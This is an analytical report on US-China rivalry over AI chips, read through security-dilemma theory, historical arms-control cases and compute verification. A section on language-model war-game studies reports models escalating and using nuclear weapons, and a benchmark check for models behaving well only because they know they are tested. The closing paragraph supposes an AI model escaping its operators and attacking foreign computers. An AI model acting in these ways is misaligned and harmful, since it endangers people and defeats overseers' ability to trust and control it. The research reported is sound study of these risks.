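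Senior Democrats had also accused the Commerce Department of failing to stop the flow of chips to China. Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar of international affairs, concluded in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* that domestic pressure and a struggle between government departments were behind the rule. The Commerce Department's announcement supports part of this, since the department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work. If Chinese leaders believed Chen, they would have less reason to treat the rule as a new sign of hostility. But China's foreign ministry publicly called the rule an attempt to suppress Chinese industry.

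### How each government reads the record

Washington argues that China blurred the line between its companies and its army and set out to dominate chipmaking well before 2022. The United States then restricted the most dangerous technology and left most other trade alone. When China objected to a rule about subsidiaries, it threatened global rare earth supplies, including those of countries with no part in the dispute. On this reading, Pax Silica is a sensible response to a supplier that has shown it will use its power.

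Sullivan's speech and the Huawei guidance are hard to reconcile with this account. A state worried only about American chips in Chinese weapons doesn't need the largest possible lead, and it has no obvious reason to discourage a Malaysian company from buying a Chinese chip. American officials did have a legal argument that Huawei's chips probably relied on American technology obtained in breach of the controls. They might also argue, perhaps sincerely, that any lead in AI has military value, but that argument would justify restricting almost anything.

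Beijing argues that the United States uses security as an excuse to hold back a competitor. Each round of US controls was broader than the last, and Washington extended them to other countries' trade with China. Chinese officials describe their own restrictions as countermeasures, and the sequence of events supports this more often than not. They describe WAICO as an organization for everyone.

The Chinese account leaves out how large some of China's replies were. The US Affiliates Rule extended restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies, but China's October 2025 controls would have affected factories in dozens of countries. China also wanted to do without foreign chips long before anyone cut off its supply, although a country can want self-sufficiency out of fear, as Japan's officers did.

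Neither government's public explanations show whether it would stop if it felt safe, because a greedy government would give the same reasons. A dispute about chips and minerals also offers few acts that might distinguish fear from greed, such as leaving a harmless neighbour alone. The record does show that the United States wants to keep China behind in AI and that China refuses to stay behind. These aims conflict even if both countries hold them out of fear.

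### What doesn't fit a spiral

Both countries have loosened restrictions as well as tightened them. Within eight months of 2025, the United States abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, suspended the Affiliates Rule and allowed the H200 sales. China suspended its most powerful trade restriction for a year and then extended the suspension. The two countries traded about $580 billion of goods in 2024, two years into the chip controls, though tariffs cut that trade sharply in 2025. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026.

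The truce is good evidence against the simplest version of the spiral model, but it has at least two possible explanations. Trump and Xi may each have accepted that the other had acted partly out of fear. Or they may have learned how much they could hurt each other, and stopped escalating without any more trust than before. The short extension, the unrepealed rules on both sides and the new chip controls a week later favour the second explanation.

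Leaders may also have drawn the wrong lesson from the truce. Because Washington had suspended an export control in exchange for rare earths, Chinese leaders could conclude that threats work, which is the risk described in the deterrence model. American leaders could conclude that they should depend less on China, a view reflected in Pax Silica.

Countries between the two powers have so far not split into rival camps as Europe did before 1914. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, told its parliament in September 2026 that it was considering China's invitation to join WAICO. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that one-to-one comparisons between the two were not very meaningful and that Singapore would consider its interests in each case. The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was in Beijing less than a week after signing the San Francisco Declaration. According to The Straits Times' *Amid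 US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*, he said that some division might be inevitable in sensitive areas but that Singapore wanted to use the best technology from anywhere. Officials from the two countries had just finished comparing their AI rules so that companies would not have to comply twice.

Australia, another signatory, agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance within days of the declaration, according to The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. The newspaper's editorial compares the groupings to NATO and the Warsaw Pact but concedes that Pax Silica contains no promise of mutual defence. Hedging like Australia's slows the process in which each new member makes the remaining neutral countries more valuable. But it depends on Washington tolerating it, and the August draft suggests that some officials had already lost patience.

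The technology also limits how far the two sides can separate. García-Herrero (2026) argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that governments can split the supply of hardware, because they can count chips and stop shipments, but not the supply of software. Anyone can download Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and their makers can't recall them. A country could therefore buy American chips and run Chinese models on them, whatever agreements it had signed.

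Minerals tie the two sides together more firmly for now. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The Standard. Pax Silica's members will need years to build enough refineries of their own, and China will need years to match the best foreign chips. Until then each can do the other serious damage, which is probably the main reason the 2025 truce has held. Both governments are spending heavily to end their dependence on each other. If they succeed, each will be safer from the other's export controls but will also have less to lose by imposing its own.

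## What statistics, experiments and simulations show

Political scientists have counted hundreds of past disputes to find out how often arms races and alliances end in war, because the history of one rivalry can't show this. Other researchers study motives more directly, through surveys and laboratory games. More recently, some have put language models in charge of imaginary countries.

### Arms races and war

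The statistical debate began in earnest with *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979), which compared 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, Wallace multiplied the rates at which the two sides had been expanding their forces, and he called a high result an arms race. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes with an arms race and only 3 of the other 71. The article appeared during the American debate over SALT II, a treaty to limit nuclear weapons, and it contradicted the maxim that a country that wants peace should prepare for war.

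Wallace's result depended heavily on how he counted. He scored each pair of states by multiplying the yearly growth rates of their military spending. A pair growing at 30% and 3% would score 90, about the same as a pair each growing at 9.5%, although only one state in the first pair is arming quickly. He also split the world wars into pairs of enemies, so three allies fighting three others would count as nine wars, even if one quarrel started them all. One of his cases was the Soviet Union's war with Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was almost over.

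Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, tried to replicate the finding with major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. He counted an arms race only if both sides' military spending had grown by an average of at least 8% a year over the previous three years, and he found almost no link between arms races and escalation. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried several definitions of an arms race on several lists of disputes. She found a positive link every time, and leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference.

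| Data | Disputes with an arms race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, one of his tests | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's definition | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data on confrontations between strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Diehl's and Sample's figures differ less than their conclusions do. In both, war followed about a quarter of the arms races. But Diehl had only 13 races, so chance would produce a gap as large as his about 30% of the time, compared with about three times in 10,000 for a gap as large as Sample's. The link therefore seems real but far weaker than Wallace thought. He had called arms races an early warning of war, but on Sample's figures that warning would be false about three times out of four. It would also miss 17 of the 31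 wars, which had no arms race before them.

A list of disputes leaves out any arms race that deterred both sides from a dispute. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem in 2005 by identifying arms races between strategic rivals whether or not they were in a dispute. They still found that disputes and wars were more likely during arms races, which counts against the idea that races usually keep the peace.

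None of this proves that the races caused the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if something else, such as a quarrel over territory, made states both arm and fight. Suppose that arming has no effect on whether states fight, and that 40% of bitter quarrels and 5% of minor ones end in war. If 60% of disputes with an arms race are bitter, but only 9% of those without one are, then war will follow 26% of disputes with an arms race and 8% of those without one, which matches Sample's percentages.

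The counts are even less useful for judging intent. The totals would be the same whether greedy states started all 14 of the races that ended in war in Sample's figures or none of them. To find out, a researcher would have to judge each government's motives from the kind of evidence that still divides historians of 1914. The percentages are also a poor forecast for the United States and China, because nearly all the wars between major powers in these data happened before nuclear weapons existed.

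### Whether alliances deter or provoke

The effect of an alliance seems to depend on what its members promise each other. In a 2003 study of military disputes between 1816 and 1944, the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds found that a state was less likely to face a challenge if its allies had promised to defend it. It was more likely to start a dispute if its allies had promised to join its attack or to stay neutral.

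Military preparation in peacetime also seems to help deter challengers. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes a study in which states whose alliances required close military coordination were 23% less likely to be targeted in a military dispute than states whose alliances required little. If the yearly risk with little coordination were 4%, the risk with close coordination would be about 3%.

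In *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (2015), Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers used a different design. They looked at ten-year periods, noted whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth year, and compared the amount of conflict before and after. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015) summarizes their evidence as showing that alliances do not prevent war. Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers also argued that defensive alliances can provoke conflict.

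Comparing a state's disputes before and after it joins an alliance can make a useful alliance look harmful, because states tend to look for allies when they expect trouble. Suppose a state normally has a 5% chance of a military dispute each year, and a new danger would raise that to 12%. The state signs a defence pact, which lowers the chance to 9%. Disputes are now more likely than they were before the danger arose, even though the pact prevents a quarter of those that would otherwise occur. Comparing states that have allies with states that don't can instead make alliances look more protective than they are, because a state that strong partners want to defend may have been safer to begin with.

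Leeds and Johnson, in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that their evidence for deterrence holds under many of the changes their critics made to the design. In *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, the political scientist James Morrow argued that both they and their critics had included cases that couldn't settle the question. He re-analysed both data sets and found signs that alliances deter when the two sides have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke only when they don't. One possible reason is that a pact against an old enemy reveals little that the enemy hadn't already assumed, while a pact against anyone else may be the first sign of hostility.

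Findings about alliances depend on definitions as much as findings about arms races do. Williams, in *Alliances and War*, ran a simple test on pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014 and found no significant link between defensive alliances and the start of confrontations, in either direction. He suspects his measure was too blunt. In 2011, Leeds and Jesse Johnson found strong evidence of deterrence after leaving out alliances that could not have deterred the challenger, such as secret ones and ones that applied only to a different enemy.

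### Groupings that promise no defence

These results don't carry over directly to Pax Silica or WAICO, because neither obliges its members to fight for one another. A defence pact deters by making an attacker expect more opponents. A group that shares minerals, chips or research doesn't create that expectation, so it should deter very little. But it may still provoke outsiders, as a defence pact can, if they expect it to make its members much stronger.

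The closest thing to an AI grouping in the statistics is the defence cooperation agreement, under which two countries work together on matters such as military exercises, arms sales and joint research without promising to defend each other. Countries have signed more than 2,000 of these since 1980. Williams describes research by Brandon Kinne, who found in 2020 that countries with such an agreement are more likely to be at peace with each other. But friendly countries are also more likely to sign one in the first place. The finding also concerns only the two partners, while the worry about AI groupings is how a country outside them will react.

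### How people read a rival's moves

Survey experiments address motive more directly, because researchers can change one detail of a situation for a random group of people and compare their answers with everyone else's. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran matching experiments in China and the United States. In both countries, they found the failure to recognize the other side's fear that Butterfield had attributed to leaders, especially among the Chinese respondents.

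The usual remedy is to ask people to see the situation from the other side's perspective. When the researchers did this, people's policy preferences changed significantly, but often towards escalation instead of cooperation. The result depended on what people already believed about the rival. An American who thinks China only wants to protect its coast will probably imagine a nervous government, while one who thinks China wants to dominate Asia will imagine a government waiting for its chance and may become more hawkish.

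By contrast, *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) re-analyses data from surveys and experiments in both countries and concludes that taking the other side's perspective reduced support for escalation. Little of this effect came from a better understanding of the security dilemma, and nationalism consistently predicted hawkish views. An average can also hide opposite reactions. If 60% of people become 5 points less willing to escalate and 40% become 5 points more willing, average support falls by one point, but a leader who depends on the 40% comes under more pressure to escalate.

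Reminding people of reasons for calm doesn't seem to help much either. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed the American and Chinese publics in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four things that scholars expect to ease the security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. But a survey prompt is a weak treatment, and years of dealing with a restrained rival might do more.

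Skill at seeing another person's view doesn't explain the difference between the two countries. Abbe (2026) describes an experiment in which someone asks a volunteer to move objects on a grid, where only the volunteer can see some of the objects. About 65% of the American students, but only one Chinese student, got confused at least once by an object the other person couldn't see. Yet Kertzer, Brutger and Quek's surveys found stronger security dilemma thinking among the Chinese respondents, so working out what someone can see is evidently a different task from working out what a rival country wants.

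Power affects these judgments too. In survey experiments in China and the United States, people who imagined leading a powerful country felt more threatened by a neighbour acquiring nuclear weapons than did people who imagined leading a weak one. This suggests that being strong may not make states feel more secure.

Some public attitudes look less hostile. Quek and Eddy Yeung (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, asked people about trade during the dispute between the United States and China. When both countries stood to gain, people wanted their own to gain more. This wish faded when the other country would lose, so they didn't seem to want harm to the rival as an end in itself. In terms of the economic models described earlier, they cared about being ahead but would give up little to make the other side worse off.

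Kertzer examined 162 pairs of experimental results, each comparing political elites with the public, and concluded that scholars exaggerate the difference between them. Experiments on ordinary people may therefore help explain leaders' choices, even though ordinary people don't decide whether to restrict chip exports or mobilize an army. In other experiments, he and his colleagues found that groups were as prone to hawkish biases as individuals, and that groups changed their first impressions of a rival less than individuals did when they received new information. A cabinet may therefore fail to correct its members' mistakes.

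The speed of a decision also seems to matter. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combined an experiment on time pressure with surveys, Cold War texts and a study of Ronald Reagan. They found that quick, intuitive thinking favours retaliation and standing firm, as the deterrence model recommends, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. A leader who has three weeks to answer a rival's new export control may therefore respond differently from one who has an hour to decide whether a cyberattack has begun.

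### Games in the laboratory

In a laboratory game, the researcher sets what the players can gain, so nobody has to guess whether one of them was hostile from the start. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) used such a game to test Fearon's explanations for war. Conflict rose sharply when power was about to shift and the players could not commit to a future division. Under those conditions, private information made no significant difference. This supports Fearon's argument about the commitment problem.

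In *Nuclear Proliferation and the Use of Nuclear Options*, Quek (2016) gave players an option that worked like a nuclear strike and favored whoever used it first. Two players mostly refrained from using it, but players were significantly more likely to use it when more than two had the option. This result is relevant to rival blocs, though the experiment didn't include alliances, which might reduce the number of independent decisions or add new quarrels.

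In another experiment, which separated fear from greed more directly, 127 American adults watched real television interviews in which experts described economic ties with China either favourably or unfavourably. Those who saw the favourable version made fewer pre-emptive strikes against Chinese opponents, but not against Japanese ones. The strikes were mainly defensive, not attempts to gain something. This is about the clearest evidence that fear alone can lead people to attack, but the sample was small.

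In a laboratory version of the security dilemma, players cooperated significantly less often than the formal model predicted, and their cooperation depended heavily on how much they trusted each other at the start. The models described earlier may therefore underestimate how often security seekers escalate. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, for instance, assume that players weigh every piece of evidence correctly.

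Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) let players build up weapons before deciding whether to attack. A balance of power kept the peace, and trade that benefited both sides lowered the risk of confrontation without necessarily preventing a costly arms race. Similarly, the United States and China have kept trading on a huge scale while competing over chips. Deterrence also worked better when players couldn't see each other's weapons, perhaps because they couldn't be sure of winning. Many proposals for AI assume that openness makes a race safer, so this result is a reason to ask what each kind of openness would reveal.

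Perspective-taking had better results in a negotiation than in the surveys. Abbe describes a Canadian experiment in which pairs of people simulated an arms race over several rounds, each trying to maximize their own gains. Players who were good at seeing the other side's view did better for themselves, and when both players were good at it, they gained more together and reached more peaceful outcomes. Players who felt more sympathy for their opponent did worse for themselves, and pairs with more sympathy reached fewer peaceful outcomes.

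Unlike survey respondents, the players could talk face to face and adjust their offers, which may explain why they could use what they learned about the other side to reach an agreement. But Abbe also cites a review of many experiments, which found that taking the other side's perspective usually helps the person who does it, and helps both sides only when they see the task as shared. So a government that studies its rival closely may just become better at exploiting it.

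### Language models as decision makers

In January 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early test of how language models behave in charge of countries. Copies of the same model ran eight imaginary states and chose their diplomatic and military actions over two simulated weeks. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all now long out of date. With every model, the states tended to escalate and build up arms against each other, even in simulations that began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

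Newer models still escalate. In a 2026 study, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three of them play one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games.

A broader test from the same year covers everyday risks as well as military ones. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, took entries from a database of AI risks and had a language model turn them into 1,535 short scenarios, each built on one of six simple games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. Across 15 models, the choice was the best one for the two sides together 61% of the time. The results for four of the models show how widely they differed:

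| Model | Chose the action best for both sides in prisoner's dilemmas | Chose it in stag hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 57% |

A model that escalates in a prisoner's dilemma is only following the payoffs in its instructions, which doesn't make it hostile. Escalating in a stag hunt reveals more, because it suggests the model doubts that the other side will hold back. Gemini 3 Flash behaved much like a self-interested player that trusts its rival. GPT-5.2 held back more often in the prisoner's dilemma, where restraint went against its own interest, than in the stag hunt, where restraint could have brought its best result. This fits neither a greedy state nor a security seeker.

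Changing the rules of the games improved the results by up to 31%, and adding a mediator worked best. Cobben and colleagues also checked the written reasoning of ten models and found signs in only 0.34% of the samples that a model was behaving well just because it knew it was being tested. But a language model wrote the scenarios, another run of the same model selected them, and two people checked only 30. Two of the 15 models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, were no longer available when the researchers repeated part of the test, and newer models may choose differently.

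These simulations matter if officials ask language models for advice or let them make decisions. A government that consulted Grok 4.1 Fast about autonomous weapons could have received the opposite advice from one that consulted Claude 4.5 Opus, even if neither government was more hostile than the other. If two rivals both relied on a model that tends to escalate, they might enter a race that officials on both sides would not have chosen themselves.

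These simulations are weak evidence about what governments do without advice from AI models. Given the same games and payoffs, models held back from 2% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, so the results reflect how each company trained its model at least as much as the situation. The instructions also state what each side wants, which real governments have to guess. Unlike governments, the models don't answer to voters or an army and have no cities to lose.

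Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and 214 national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on strategy but differed significantly on particular actions, and in a crisis one such action may be enough to start a spiral of escalation.

The methods differ most in how much control the researcher has over the players' aims:

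| Type of study | What it can establish about intent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Counts of arms races and wars** | Nothing directly, only whether races tend to come before wars | The same quarrel may cause both the race and the war |
| **Counts of alliances and disputes** | Nothing directly, only whether disputes become more or less common | States look for allies when they already expect trouble |
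| **Survey experiments** | Whether people who feel threatened support escalation | Respondents bear no responsibility for what follows |
| **Laboratory games** | Whether players escalate when the rules give them no hostile aim | Low stakes and little shared history |
| **Language-model simulations** | Whether a particular model escalates when it knows both sides' aims | Results depend on the model's training and the wording of the scenario |

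## How states can show that they are not hostile

Rivals that already trust each other can usually cooperate, but the United States and China start with little trust. Promises do little to build it, because a greedy state can make the same ones. A costly signal is an action that shows peaceful aims because a greedy state would lose too much by imitating it. Kydd, whose model explained how a build-up can make a rational rival more suspicious, also worked out when a concession can make the rival less suspicious.

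### What a concession has to cost

Suppose that in the earlier stag hunt A is a security seeker, but B thinks there is a 40% chance that A is greedy. That is above the 33% limit, so both sides escalate and get 0. If A could convince B that it only wanted security, both would hold back and A would get 1. A greedy A would gain even more from B's trust, because it would get 1.5 by escalating while B held back.

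State A therefore needs a concession that would make a security seeker lose less than 1 and a greedy state lose more than 1.5. Burning money won't work, because both kinds of state would lose the same amount. A has to give up something that a greedy state values more than a security seeker does, such as forces useful mainly for an invasion.

Suppose A can withdraw troops from B's border. Every 10,000 troops it withdraws cost a security seeker 0.1 in lost protection. They cost a greedy state 0.25, because it also loses a chance of conquest. If n is the number of troops in tens of thousands, the two conditions are

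0.1n < 1 and 0.25n > 1.5,

so A must withdraw more than 60,000 troops but fewer than 100,000.

If A withdraws only 30,000 troops, B learns nothing about A's intentions, because a greedy state would also give up 0.75 to gain 1.5 by deceiving B. B's mistrust stays at 40%, and A has weakened its border for no benefit. If A withdraws 120,000, B believes that A is not hostile, but A has given up 1.2 for a peace worth 1.

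The range narrows if A also doubts B. A greedy B would take advantage of A's restraint, so B's trust is worth less to A. If A sees a 10% chance that B is greedy, only withdrawals of between 54,000 and 80,000 troops would both convince B and be worth the risk to A. At 25% the range is 45,000 to 50,000, and above about 29% no withdrawal would do both.

Kydd's central result, which is more general, is that two security seekers can reassure each other if such states are more willing than greedy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In his model, a state signals that it is a security seeker by showing restraint in a first round with lower stakes. This restraint can also benefit the state immediately if its rival shows restraint too.

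Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, describe a long-running dispute about how often such signals exist. Some scholars think states must always assume the worst about each other. Others think a peaceful state can always find a gesture that is costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk. In the example, such a gesture exists when A's mistrust is low but not when it is high, so each side is right in some cases. This limits reassurance as a policy, because states need it most when mistrust is high.

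### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850. The Soviets also let American inspectors into their missile bases, which earlier Soviet leaders had refused to do.

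The treaty was only a moderately convincing signal, because a greedy Soviet government might have accepted it too. Each side kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, and in return for the Soviet missiles, the United States gave up missiles in West Germany that could have hit Soviet territory within minutes.

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, whether or not the West did anything in return. It would disband six tank divisions based in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and withdraw units trained for assault landings and river crossings. The Soviet Union would have needed those forces much more to invade West Germany than to defend itself.

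American beliefs about Soviet intentions changed slowly. In May 1988 Reagan said in Moscow that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. But in January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new national security adviser, warned that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western allies, and President George H. W. Bush's administration spent months reviewing its policy. Later that year communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, and the Soviet army did not intervene to save them.

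The figures below are invented, but they show how a series of steps can change the mind of an observer who starts out 70% sure that the Soviet Union is greedy.

| Step | Chance that a greedy state would take it | Chance that a security seeker would | Mistrust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 50% | 90% | 56% |
| Troop cuts | 20% | 70% | 27% |
| Letting Eastern Europe go | 2% | 50% | 1% |

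The main rival explanation is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the competition. Its economic growth had slowed badly, and the price of oil, its main export, collapsed in 1986. By many estimates, military spending took up 15% or more of national output. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that this decline largely explains the Soviet retreat.

If they are right, the troop cuts revealed less about Soviet aims than they seemed to. Suppose there was a 60% chance, rather than 20%, that poverty would have forced a greedy Soviet Union to make the same cuts. The cuts would then have lowered the observer's mistrust only from 56% to 53%.

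Economic weakness explains why Gorbachev wanted to spend less, but it explains less well why he gave up the units most useful for an attack, or why he didn't use the large army he still had in Eastern Europe. Decline doesn't always make states peaceful, as Japan showed in 1941. Having fewer Soviet tanks in Germany also made the United States safer, whatever the reason for their removal.

Gorbachev's case is less encouraging for a state considering concessions. Jervis describes a "revisionist" school of historians who think the United States never reciprocated and kept demanding more until the Soviet bloc, and then the Soviet Union, fell apart. Gorbachev's concessions may have been sincere and effective as signals, but still too large for his state to survive. Jervis also cites the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov, who privately told an American reporter in 1946 that Moscow would meet Western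 concessions with further demands.

Chinese leaders have reason to remember this. As Katzke and Futerman point out, Amodei has written that a coalition of democracies with military superiority in AI might achieve an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved. A Chinese official who read that would be unlikely to conclude that concessions were safe.

### When inspection helps an attacker

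Inspections can make a concession more convincing, because the rival doesn't have to take it on trust. But Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections are also the main obstacle to arms control, because they have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger it. According to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the information that inspectors need may also reveal a state's other capabilities, or targets for an attack.

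Suppose a state would gain 30 by secretly breaking an agreement and lose 20 if inspectors caught it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught is above 60%. If each visit has a 20% chance of finding a hidden programme, four visits give a 59% chance and five give 67%, so the agreement needs five. Now suppose the inspected state loses 2 from each visit, because it reveals secrets that would help an attacker, and gains 8 from avoiding an arms race. The state will accept no more than four visits, so the two sides go on arming, although both would prefer not to. If a better method of inspection cut the loss to 1.5 per visit, the state would lose 7.5 from five visits and the agreement could go ahead.

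The Soviet Union had a strong reason to refuse inspectors in 1961, when it had only four intercontinental missiles. Anyone who confirmed that number on the ground would also have learned where to aim to destroy them. By 1987 it had thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines, so inspectors could count its medium-range missiles without threatening its ability to retaliate.

American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence agencies had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq in December 1998. A government that might receive inspectors next could reasonably worry about both events.

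New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* outlines Vaynman's later argument that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control agreements easier to reach. Gorbachev's rise to power seems to fit this argument.

### What inspectors could learn about compute

An agreement on AI might limit the size of training runs or require certain tests before a developer releases a model. There are three main ways to check compliance using hardware.

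| Method | What it could show | What it would miss | What it would give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry** | How many advanced chips a state has, and where | What the chips are doing, and any chips nobody registered | A map of the state's computing power |
| **Data-centre inspection** | Whether the declared chips are there, and whether their wiring suits a large training run | Work done before or after the visit | Building layouts, power supplies and security weaknesses |
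| **On-chip reporting** | How much computing a chip has done, and perhaps whether it matches a declared training run | Chips without the feature, or with a successful hack | Working patterns, and possibly a way for outsiders to interfere |

A registry doesn't need many inspectors. Suppose a data centre has declared 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who look for 300 serial numbers, chosen at random, have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. Chips that never entered the registry, including smuggled ones and those a country makes for itself, are a harder problem. As China's own chip production grows, a registry based on the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC will cover less of its computing power.

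Inspecting a data centre raises the same difficulty as the four Soviet missiles. Under the system of mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, each side would want to know exactly how the other's data centres get their power and cooling. Inspectors could limit the damage by counting chips, checking cables and staying out of the rest of the building, but they would then learn less about the data centre's purpose.

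On-chip reporting could protect secrets better. During training, a chip could periodically record a "hash" of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model but doesn't reveal its contents. The developer would later show, to an inspector or on a sealed computer that both sides trusted, that the declared training process produces those codes. The inspector could then confirm the size and type of the training run without taking away a copy of the model.

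Both sides would also have to trust the chip. China would often rely on American-designed hardware to prove its own good behaviour. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 because they were worried about hidden "backdoors" that might let outsiders track its chips or switch them off. That December, Nvidia said it had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. American officials could use such a feature to catch smugglers, so it would do little to reassure Beijing. A separate monitoring device that engineers from both countries had designed and examined would be easier to accept.

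*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, found that states could eventually verify compliance with AI agreements through six largely independent methods. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat all six. But the study also found that many of the necessary tools did not yet exist or had not been tested against a determined attacker. By December 2026 Washington and Beijing had not announced plans to use any of these methods on each other.

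### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have started with easier subjects. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but neither side's official account of the talks explicitly mentioned the two countries' competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

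In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Days later, at a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up the channel and to hold a regular dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

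Bessent said on 10 November that the US-China dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But VOA reported that the warning channel was not yet working in mid-November and that officials still relied on direct contact. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

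Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", and Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should never carry out major military action without human involvement.

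That agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Washington has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

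The costly-signal test gives the following results:

| Step | What a greedy government would lose by agreeing | Strength as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Almost nothing, since it wants to control its own missiles too | Very weak |
| Channel for AI incidents | Little, until it has an embarrassing accident to report | Weak until somebody uses it |
| Sharing methods for testing models | Some expertise, though it chooses what to share | Weak to moderate |
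| Human involvement in major military action | Speed in a war, if it keeps its word | Weak without a text or any monitoring |

The military agreement could become a stronger signal if it placed a real limit on automation. At present, a government could make the promise and ignore it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents can. A real limit would therefore hinder an army planning a surprise attack more than one planning to defend itself.

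An agreement can be useful even if it is a weak signal of peaceful intent. The incident channel's main purpose is to prevent the conflict trap that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe, in which one side doesn't know that the other has misread it. If an American model escaped its operators' control and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate, even if it didn't prove that the United States is peaceful in general.

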